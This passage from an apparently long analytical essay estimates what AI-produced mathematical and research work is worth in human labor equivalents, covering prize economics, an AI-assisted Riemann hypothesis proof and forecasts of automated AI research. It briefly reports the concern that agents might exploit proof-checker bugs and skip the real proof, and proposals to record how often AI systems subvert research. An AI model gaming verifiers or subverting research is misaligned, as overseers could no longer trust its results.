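| February 2026 | 5 pages | about 6 to 8 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 10 of 10 |

The February figure is an informal count from Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). The October figure, from First Proof (2026), does not account for flaws in citation and exposition. In the October batch, the best single system solved nine problems for a total of $1,888.

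If each of those ten problems had taken its contributor 100 hours, the human cost would be $15,000 per problem, compared with about $210 per correct solution from that system. The 100 hours are invented, but a contributor could supply the real figure, which nobody could do for the unit distance problem. The comparison should also include checking, which cost about $1,850 per solution if each of the 30 referees in June worked two eight-hour days. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the organizers had learned from the first batch how hard AI-written proofs are to check, because their errors are unlike the ones people make.

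The problems are not a random sample of research. Before the June test, contributors tried their candidates on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. The organizers then dropped two candidates because the literature already contained relevant results, and the public models had solved none of the remaining ten. This screening makes the set harder for AI than ordinary unpublished lemmas would be, while the page limits make it easier by excluding long arguments. Familiarity also mattered. Three systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar result, but none made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem.

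A more serious limitation is that the set contains only problems that people have solved. It leaves out questions that mathematicians gave up on after a year of work, so the recorded times would be too short to represent open problems. The results also don't justify extrapolating from a lemma that took a month to a conjecture that has been open for decades, since the conjecture may need a different kind of idea rather than more of the same work.

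First Proof could reduce this problem by recruiting mathematicians at the start of their projects and having them log their hours, including hours spent on questions they later abandon. AI systems could then try all the questions. After a few years, researchers could use the logs to estimate how the chance of success changes as fruitless work accumulates, which they need to know to choose a value of *a*.

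## What prizes reveal about the cost and value of research

The unit distance problem and the Millennium problems had no human solutions whose cost could be estimated, but sponsors had offered prizes for solving them. The sponsors set the amounts before any AI system tried the problems, so hindsight cannot have distorted the amounts. Still, a prize usually can't stand in for the missing human cost the way a market price could, because sponsors seldom try to match the cost of the work and contestants seldom work only for the money.

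### Prizes, grants and patents

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever first achieves a stated result. Economists compare it with grants and contracts, which pay for research whether or not it succeeds, and with patents, which let the inventor charge higher prices for as long as the monopoly lasts.

Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) argued that the best choice among research contracts, patents and prizes depends on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. A sponsor who knows a result's value and the cost of getting it can contract with the right number of researchers. If researchers know much more than the sponsor about an invention's value, a patent has the advantage that the reward rises with that value. A prize avoids monopoly pricing, but the sponsor has to set the amount without this information. Prizes and patents can also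 attract too many contestants, because each one ignores how entering lowers everyone else's chance of winning.

The prize amount is therefore the sponsor's guess at what the result is worth. Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) proposed replacing that guess with a market price. A government would auction a patent, pay the inventor the winning bid plus a markup, and usually make the invention free for everyone to use. In a few randomly chosen cases, the winning bidder would get the patent, so that bidders had a reason to bid seriously. This would not work for a theorem, because nobody can own one and charge others for using it.

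### The entry condition

A simple model shows how a purse relates to the cost of research. Suppose that *N* equally capable teams each spend *c* on a contest that one of them is sure to win. The winner gets a purse *V* plus prestige and other benefits worth *R*. Each team has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so its average gain is (*V* + *R*)/*N*. If teams care only about this average, new ones will enter as long as it exceeds *c*. Entry stops when

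N × c = V + R

The left side is the teams' total spending. The results below are for a $1 million purse and teams that each spend $300,000, or one researcher-year.

| Value of prestige | Teams | Total spending | Purse as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3.3 | $1 million | 100% |
| $2 million | 10 | $3 million | 33% |
| $9 million | 33 | $10 million | 10% |

The purse equals total spending only if prestige is worth nothing. It then matches the whole field's cost per success, including the losers' work, even though the winner spent only $300,000. If prestige has value, the purse understates total spending by an unknown amount.

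The purse can also be higher than the total spent on trying to win it. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will succeed, total spending falls to a tenth of *V* + *R*. A famous problem that looks hopeless may therefore have a large purse and almost nobody working on it.

The sponsor of a prize is willing to pay at least the prize amount for the result, assuming the sponsor means to pay. The amount does not measure the result's value to society. The sponsor might have been willing to pay ten times as much, and the people who later use a theorem for free had no part in setting the amount.

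### Spaceships and farm machinery

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first privately funded, reusable craft to carry a pilot, plus the weight of two passengers, to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in October 2004. According to the XPRIZE Foundation, 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total.

At equal odds, each team's chance at the purse was worth about $385,000, while average spending was about $3.8 million. Taken literally, the entry condition implies that everything other than the purse was worth $90 million. But the teams were far from equal. Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen spent about $25 million on SpaceShipOne, so the purse would not have covered his costs even if he had been certain to win. Before the winning flights, however, Virgin had agreed to license the technology, which gave him another source of income.

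Optimism may also explain part of the $90 million. If each of the 26 teams had believed it had a one-in-five chance of winning, the purse alone would have justified combined spending of $52 million. Luciano Kay's *The Effect of Inducement Prizes on Innovation* (2011), which examined this contest and a later one for lunar landers, found that non-monetary benefits and the technology's market potential attracted entrants more than the cash did.

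The sponsors paid an insurance premium rather than the $10 million itself. The policy would pay the purse if a team won before the deadline, so the insurer was betting that no team would.

A century of British agricultural shows provides better evidence of how much prestige matters in general than one contest can. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, 2012) studies the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for new machinery between 1839 and 1939. It compares the prizes on offer each year with the number of entries and with patents for the same kinds of technology.

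For part of the period, the society chose prize categories by a strict rotation, so the timing of a prize did not depend on which field was popular that year. Otherwise, it might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy. Prizes greatly increased entry and appeared to raise the quality of patents, especially under the rotation. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found that medals mattered more than money, and that the gains did not come merely from inventors switching between fields.

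A medal cost the society very little, so its price was a poor guide to the work it attracted. A farm machinery manufacturer can sell more machines after winning a medal. Pure mathematics offers no such sales, but a proof can bring its author a job or lasting fame.

### Erdős's checks and Clay's millions

Erdős offered sums from tens of dollars to $10,000 for solutions to his problems. Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 for a celebrated theorem about evenly spaced whole numbers. At $150 an hour, that pays for less than seven hours of work. Erdős joked that his prizes probably violated the minimum-wage law, and some winners framed their checks instead of cashing them.

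These amounts are nearly useless as estimates of cost. Erdős offered $500 for the unit distance problem, enough to pay for a little over three hours of work, while the estimates of the human alternative in the previous section began at $108,000. The amounts may contain some information about difficulty, because Erdős offered more for problems he thought were harder and raised some offers when nobody succeeded. But he could misjudge a problem's difficulty, and the size of the prize would not reveal the mistake.

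Erdős's offers had no formal rules for a proof found by AI. Erdős died in 1996, and his friend Ronald Graham, who took over the payments, died in 2020. It is unclear who would now pay OpenAI the $500 prize for the unit distance proof, or whether a person who had only typed the prompt could claim it. The publicity was surely worth far more than $500 to the company.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for each Millennium problem would pay for about 3.3 researcher-years at $300,000 per year. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) gives three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to emphasize the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognize historic achievements. Paying for the research is not among them. The amount has stayed at $1 million since 2000, while inflation has removed almost half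 of its purchasing power. A market price would have changed with inflation and with the arrival of AI systems that can prove theorems.

Grigori Perelman worked on the Poincaré conjecture for about seven years before proving it. At $300,000 a year, that is about $2.1 million of labor. He turned down the prize in 2010, so the money was evidently not his reason for doing the work.

Navier–Stokes attracted much more spending than its $1 million prize could justify. If OpenAI's $6.5 million run and the $600,000 of work by Buckmaster and Alpöge had been the only entries, the entry condition would imply that prestige, publicity and later business were worth about $6.1 million. There were probably other entries. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* hearing that Google was leading a massive effort on the problem,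 for which he considered $1 million "peanuts".

The timing of OpenAI's effort also suggests that being first mattered more than money. OpenAI launched it after hearing rumors on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without outside force. Both teams therefore spent heavily on closely related proofs, a duplication that a contract could have avoided.

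### Pricing the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is the most famous result AI has helped produce, and its cost is still largely unknown.

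*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline as October 6 to November 16. If he worked 80 hours a week for those six weeks, his time comes to 480 hours, or $72,000 at $150 an hour. This figure leaves out most of what he brought to the problem. He had planned to work on it since he was a student, and he steered Claude toward the combination of ideas that led to the proof, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

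Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing Claude used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post by an amateur who had just spent $1,300 on AI tools for a smaller problem, guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation. At a proportional price, that would be at least $1.3 million, but the guess is not based on any measurement.

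Another rough estimate comes from the length of the proof, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At an assumed 15 tokens per line, that is about 260 million tokens, which would cost $13,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million. This excludes what Claude wrote and threw away, and that amount is unknown.

| Share of tokens kept in the final proof | Total tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
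| 1 in 10 | 2.6 billion | $130,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 26 billion | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 500 | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

The last row matches the number of tokens in the Navier–Stokes run. The cost would equal the $1 million prize if about one token in 77 survived. It is therefore impossible to say whether a buyer paying list prices for this work would have profited from the prize.

The human alternative is also uncertain, but this time there is a candidate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by Kai Williams (2026), reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. The manuscript is about 900 pages long, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it is right, or nearly right, AI may have brought the solution forward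 by only a few years or even months, and Masullo's working time would give the first measure of how much human labor a Millennium problem solved by AI would have taken. Otherwise, the cost of replacing the AI's work with human labor will be as hard to estimate as before.

Forecasts are no substitute, because they can be far off. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The projected date on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the announcement. People who were this wrong about when AI would solve the problem may also have misjudged how much work remained for humans.

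### Who can collect the $1 million

The institute has not awarded the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its rules do not yet allow it to. Haberler's *Türk asıllı matematikçi 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdü!* (2026), carrying a BBC report from December 2, said the institute had not decided who would receive the money. In a statement two days later, the institute praised the proof but announced no award.

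Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The institute can relax this condition if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. After that, the institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed study by a special committee, and it makes the final decision on the prize.

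Alpöge posted Lean code on his own website, which normally would not start the two-year waiting period. Even if the institute accepted that posting as the qualifying publication, it could not award the prize before November 20, 2028. If a journal publishes a readable version at the end of 2027, the earliest award date would be the end of 2029. Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the institute did not award the prize until 2010, though under an earlier version of the rules.

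The proof is already known to be correct. Volunteers certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published a day after the release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal version of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the logic. But the institute also wants "rigorous human understanding", and it expects that to be arduous to reach.

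Credit may be harder to settle than correctness. Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible, apart from certain people connected with the institute, so Alpöge could receive the prize but Claude presumably could not. The institute can divide the money among several solvers. It also pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and can include their author in the award. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so part of the credit might belong to a rival company's model. If the institute cannot decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing.

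A prize that goes unpaid for this reason would not be evidence of the theorem's cost or value. A contestant should discount the purse for the delay and for the risk of losing a dispute over credit, so as an incentive it was always worth less than $1 million.

### When attempts become cheap

When AI makes attempts cheap, a prize's purse can far exceed the expected cost of winning it. Suppose that each attempt costs $1,000 and has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem with a $1 million purse. A company making one attempt at a time until it succeeds would need 100 attempts on average, at an expected cost of $100,000, or a tenth of the purse.

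That profit would attract competitors. If each made one attempt at the same time, and prestige were worth nothing, the entry condition would allow 1,000 of them. Together they would spend $1 million and produce about ten correct solutions, all but one of them redundant. A fall in the price of an attempt therefore need not reduce the field's total spending, and may only increase the number of attempts.

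Someone also has to check the results. If all 1,000 contestants submitted a manuscript and an expert spent two hours on each at $150 an hour, checking would cost $300,000, three times the expected cost of finding one solution. The institute avoids this cost by refusing direct submissions, which leaves the initial checking to journals and other mathematicians. A sponsor could instead require a Lean proof, so that a computer would reject most of the failures.

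Computer checking takes work of its own, which the prize money does not pay for. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI systems became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. Still, the Lean community encouraged people to develop more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and he had only just finished it when the community used it on the Riemann proof.

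If most contestants used the same few models, their attempts would also not be independent, so the prize might attract many attempts that fail in the same way and add very little to the chance of success.

People may stop competing for prizes if they expect an AI system to win first. If a year's work gives a mathematician a 10% chance of winning $1 million, the prize adds $100,000 to the expected reward for that year. An 80% chance that an AI system will get there first reduces that to $20,000. Grey Enlightenment points out that an unsuccessful approach earns little or no credit unless it is publishable by itself, so someone who is overtaken can lose years of work. A prize meant to encourage people to attempt hard problems may then mostly reward companies that would have attempted them anyway.

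A sponsor who wanted to learn the cost of a solution could start with a small purse and raise it until somebody claimed it. But the final purse would equal the cost minus the value of the publicity. If a solution cost $100,000 and the publicity was worth $80,000, a company would accept a purse of $20,000. For a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, the lowest successful offer might well be zero.

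### Theorems and understanding

All these calculations treat the theorem as the product. The mathematician Bill Thurston disagreed in a passage that Bessis quotes: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, a famous conjecture matters mainly because people have to develop new ideas to settle it.

Bessis illustrates this with his own work. One of his best results was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which were the real innovation. He never submitted the paper on that result to a journal. His reputation came mostly from a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He argues that mathematicians could reward theorems for so long because solving a major conjecture was reliable evidence of a new concept. AI weakens that evidence, since a system may find a proof without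 producing a concept that anyone can use.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, separates labor from usefulness in another way. He borrows from the labor theory of value, in which a product's value is the working time an average producer needs to make it. The use value of a piece of mathematics comes from the later work that builds on it. Prizes, journal publication and good referee reports give visible recognition to a paper's value. If AI cuts the time needed to prove a theorem from ten years to a week, the theorem's labor value falls sharply, but later mathematicians can use it just as much as before. A prize based on a problem's difficulty and one based on its usefulness would then need to offer very different amounts.

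The case for counting solved problems is that the count is hard to manipulate. Mathematicians chose the famous ones long before language models existed, and a proof checker's result does not depend on how impressive an answer sounds. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many were solved each year. The average was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, compared with 13 in 2026, all with AI. Three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's list, and one solution is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which no proof checker can confirm as physics. Even without the three unlisted problems, the number more than tripled.

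The Riemann hypothesis strengthens this case because people named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a test of advanced AI, whereas AI companies can choose which Erdős problems to publicize. Tao has also said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If that is right, a proof would be evidence that the system found something new, even before anybody understands the proof.

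The proof may well contain such a connection, but Pagel notes that no human has read its 17 million lines and that "no one knows where or what" the new links are. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it offers ideas that mathematicians can apply elsewhere. It is fair to count the problem as solved when measuring what AI can prove, but the proof is not yet equal to a human one that comes with an explanation.

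Getting that explanation could be expensive, because the AI-generated written version runs to more than 250,000 pages. If specialists could read and understand ten pages an hour, reading it once would take 25,000 hours, or 12.5 researcher-years, and cost $3.75 million, nearly four times the Clay prize. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the argument, perhaps almost immediately. If they reduce it to 1,000 pages, reading it at the same pace would cost $15,000, plus the cost of simplifying it.

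## Whether labor equivalents can track progress toward automated research

The cost of one proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't show how close AI systems are to doing research by themselves, or how much they have already sped it up. Labor equivalents seem better suited to measuring both, because a laboratory can add them up across everything its AI systems do. However, if a laboratory with 100 researchers gets AI work equivalent to that of another 300, its research labor quadruples, but its models will probably improve less than four times as fast.

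### From more labor to faster progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with seven other economists, starts from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. A common form of it is

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology. For an AI laboratory, it can stand for software efficiency, or how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of computing. *R* is research input, which for now is just labor, measured in units chosen so that no other constant is needed. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. If it is 1, the same researchers produce half as much growth once the technology is twice as good.

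Quadrupling the labor makes growth four times as fast at first. If labor then stays constant, growth slows as *A* rises, and returns to its old rate when *A*^*β* has increased fourfold. By then the technology has improved fourfold if *β* is 1, 16-fold if it is 0.5, and a thousandfold if it is 0.2. The same labor equivalent can therefore speed up progress briefly or for a very long time, depending on *β*.

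Estimates of *β* vary widely between fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over about 20 doublings implies a *β* of roughly 0.2. The paper's estimate for the US economy as a whole was about 3.

For software, the economists cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, among others, as evidence that progress does not accelerate when the amount of labor is fixed, which means that *β* in the equation is not below zero. But AI labor, unlike the number of human researchers, can grow just because software improves. If AI did all the research, and its useful labor grew in proportion to *A*, the growth rate would be proportional to *A*^(1−*β*). Progress would then speed up whenever *β* was below 1, so a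 forecaster needs to know *β* at least as much as the number of researchers that AI replaces.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Let *L* be labor and *K* the computing available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. The value of extra labor then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If the elasticity is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case,

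R = L^0.5 × K^0.5

If it is 0.5, the scarcer input matters more:

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

The table shows research input when labor grows and computing stays fixed.

| Labor | Research input, elasticity 1 | Research input, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 900 | 30 | 2.0 |

Quadrupling labor doubles research input in the Cobb-Douglas case but multiplies it by only 1.6 at the lower elasticity. At that elasticity, even unlimited labor cannot more than double research input, because 1/*K* stays at 1. The feedback loop would also fade, because the labor added by better AI would barely increase research input.

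The evidence on the actual elasticity of substitution between labor and computing is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the model, labor and computing are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter. In the other, the elasticity is near zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing. The data also predate the heavy use of AI agents.

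People who do the work expect something in between. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that labor grew 900-fold while computing kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. Their estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate.

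That range falls roughly between the two values in the last row of the table. The match is loose because the researchers estimated overall progress, which includes gains from larger training runs. The interviewers also spoke to only five researchers, drawn from their own professional networks, in March 2024, when few had worked with capable agents.

Several of the researchers thought that AI could get much more out of the same chips by catching subtle mistakes before an experiment started, watching every run and stopping the hopeless ones early. One counted any experiment that answers a misguided question as a bug, and expected a significant gain from avoiding those. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better ones could help greatly. Others were doubtful because they thought good researchers already choose experiments well and companies have put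 a lot of effort into using their chips efficiently.

Better experiments have the same effect in the equation as more computing. If each experiment yields twice as much information, *K* is effectively 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, fourfold labor then raises research input about 2.7 times, and the ceiling on research input rises from 2 to 4. In the TasteVal study, which measured something close to this, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human results with less than half the chip time. TasteVal used small tasks with a clear score, so it is unknown whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory's own experiments.

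In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss algorithms that pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text. A million small experiments might miss such an idea. Automated researchers would probably make the fastest progress on improvements that show up in small tests, which labor equivalents also measure best.

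### What else a laboratory could track

Estimating *L* is difficult. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under every economic model considered, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Colleagues at METR disagree with that conclusion. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may not hold, since developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more code with AI yet took longer to finish.

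Other proposals track automation without converting it into labor equivalents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could collect. Readers are meant to combine the metrics because each is flawed.

Some of the metrics should change before a labor-equivalent figure does. Tests of AI research ability and controlled comparisons between people and AI show what a system could do, even if staff don't yet trust it with real work. A figure based on completed work would rise only after staff began delegating to the system. The earlier metrics can also give false alarms, because a system can do well on tests and still be awkward to use.

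Research headcount and the capital share would probably move later than other metrics. The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to computing and equipment instead of people. Companies may keep hiring long after AI has begun to do useful work, especially if each researcher becomes more valuable. The capital share can also change for unrelated reasons. If a laboratory spends $200 million on staff and $800 million on chips, its capital share is 80%. A 50% rise in chip prices would lift it to 86% even if no research had been automated.

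A third group of measures would cover problems that labor equivalents cannot show. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how often AI systems subvert the research process, how many errors human reviewers miss, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Two laboratories could both report AI work worth 1,000 researchers even if one reviewed that work carefully and the other hardly reviewed it at all. The paper also recommends tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, since a combined total would hide any difference.

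Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in six categories and rates how far AI automates each one. It uses its own list because the tasks in O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations, are too broad for this purpose (one includes the phrase "Analyze problems to develop solutions"). A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks of the task under close direction, 4 means it completes most of the task from a broad request, and 5 means it needs little or no human involvement.

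Such an inventory could show AI entering a new part of the job before the total hours changed much. For example, choosing which experiments to scale up might take a senior researcher an hour a week. If AI began doing this, a labor-equivalent figure would barely move, but an inventory would show the change at once if it listed the task. The inventory would be slower to show a large gain on a task that AI already leads, because the rating could stay at 4 even if the time saved doubled.

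A simple count of automated tasks could also mislead. If AI fully took over 54 of 60 tasks, but the other six had taken up half of researchers' hours, 90% of the tasks would be automated, yet a researcher doing the same work as before would be at most twice as fast. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks must be automated for progress to take off. Future AI systems might also do research in ways that do not resemble the list at all.

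Anthropic's own policy instead measures how fast capabilities improve. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires that capabilities improve, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in an early November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

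The observed pace of AI progress is the most relevant measure, but it lags because an idea doesn't affect any score until it has gone into a finished model. Waiting until AI can replace researchers entirely could mean detecting acceleration even later. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

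### How forecasters use one company's speedup

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. In November 2026 it moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate.

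That estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured both with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then made a rough guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the increase:

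1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Other plausible inputs give quite different results.

| Overall speedup | Share of the increase due to AI | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.60 |

METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. Its estimate is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from companies other than Anthropic, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the apparent acceleration. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration only corrects an old error. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

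The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Lorica writes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in choosing an elasticity.

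Cotra works backward from the speedup to a labor equivalent. A model's capability depends on its software and on the compute used to train it, so if only the software improves faster, it has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is right if software supplied between two-thirds and half of past progress. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, then squares it, assuming the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, to get 4 to 9 times as much labor.

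Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10. This means researchers who do everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's literal reading of the fourfold claim also refers to researchers' speed. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x, but this is weak confirmation because earlier self-reports have been unreliable.

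Squaring is the least reliable step. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 0.5, the two have equal weights, and the laboratory uses its chips no better than before, no amount of labor could make software improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, labor must substitute for experiments more easily than that or carry more weight, or AI must be making experiments more productive. Someone confident that compute is a hard bottleneck should instead conclude that METR overestimated either the acceleration or AI's part in it.

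The update's main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is a labor comparison, and Lifland and colleagues estimate its date in several ways.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
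| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much extra speedup each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |

The method closest to a labor equivalent gives the latest date, although its authors think that self-reports may be too optimistic. The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent. Most use data from or about Anthropic, and the first assumes the 1.7x speedup is correct. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. A result that surprising may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is. Discarding every simulated history that disagrees with the measurement ignores the second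 possibility.

All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disputes what happens next more than the speedup itself. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he argued that the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI keeps finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and the feedback loop increases efficiency by many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

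A speedup of 1.7 cannot settle that disagreement because it is only one point on a curve. Erdil questions how far the curve continues once the easy improvements are gone, which depends on *β* and the elasticity. Both men still considered the difference between their probabilities modest and agreed that even Erdil's is high enough to require serious planning.

### Where the unit fails

Labor equivalents have no meaning for results that people could not reach. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that AI researchers could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. If an idea depends on having read all of it, the human time needed is infinite. Including that time makes any total infinite, while leaving it out omits what may be the most important work. Speed has the same problem. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched its acceleration by hiring any number of people.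 If that is right, the replacement cost of the acceleration is undefined.

Measures in dollars also change when prices do. Suppose a job takes an expert 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000, and a model does it for $300 in tokens. The model is 20 times cheaper. If token prices fall by two-thirds and wages rise by 10%, it becomes 66 times cheaper, although it can't do anything new. Using one year's prices throughout, as economists do to adjust for inflation, would remove this effect. But that requires knowing what a new model's work would have cost at the old prices, and many new models had no equivalent on sale then.

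Developers have a reason to train for a measure once it becomes important. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on the capability index compared with independent tests. The opposite explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less than competitors do, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the growth rate, so tuning would have to increase over time to create a false acceleration.

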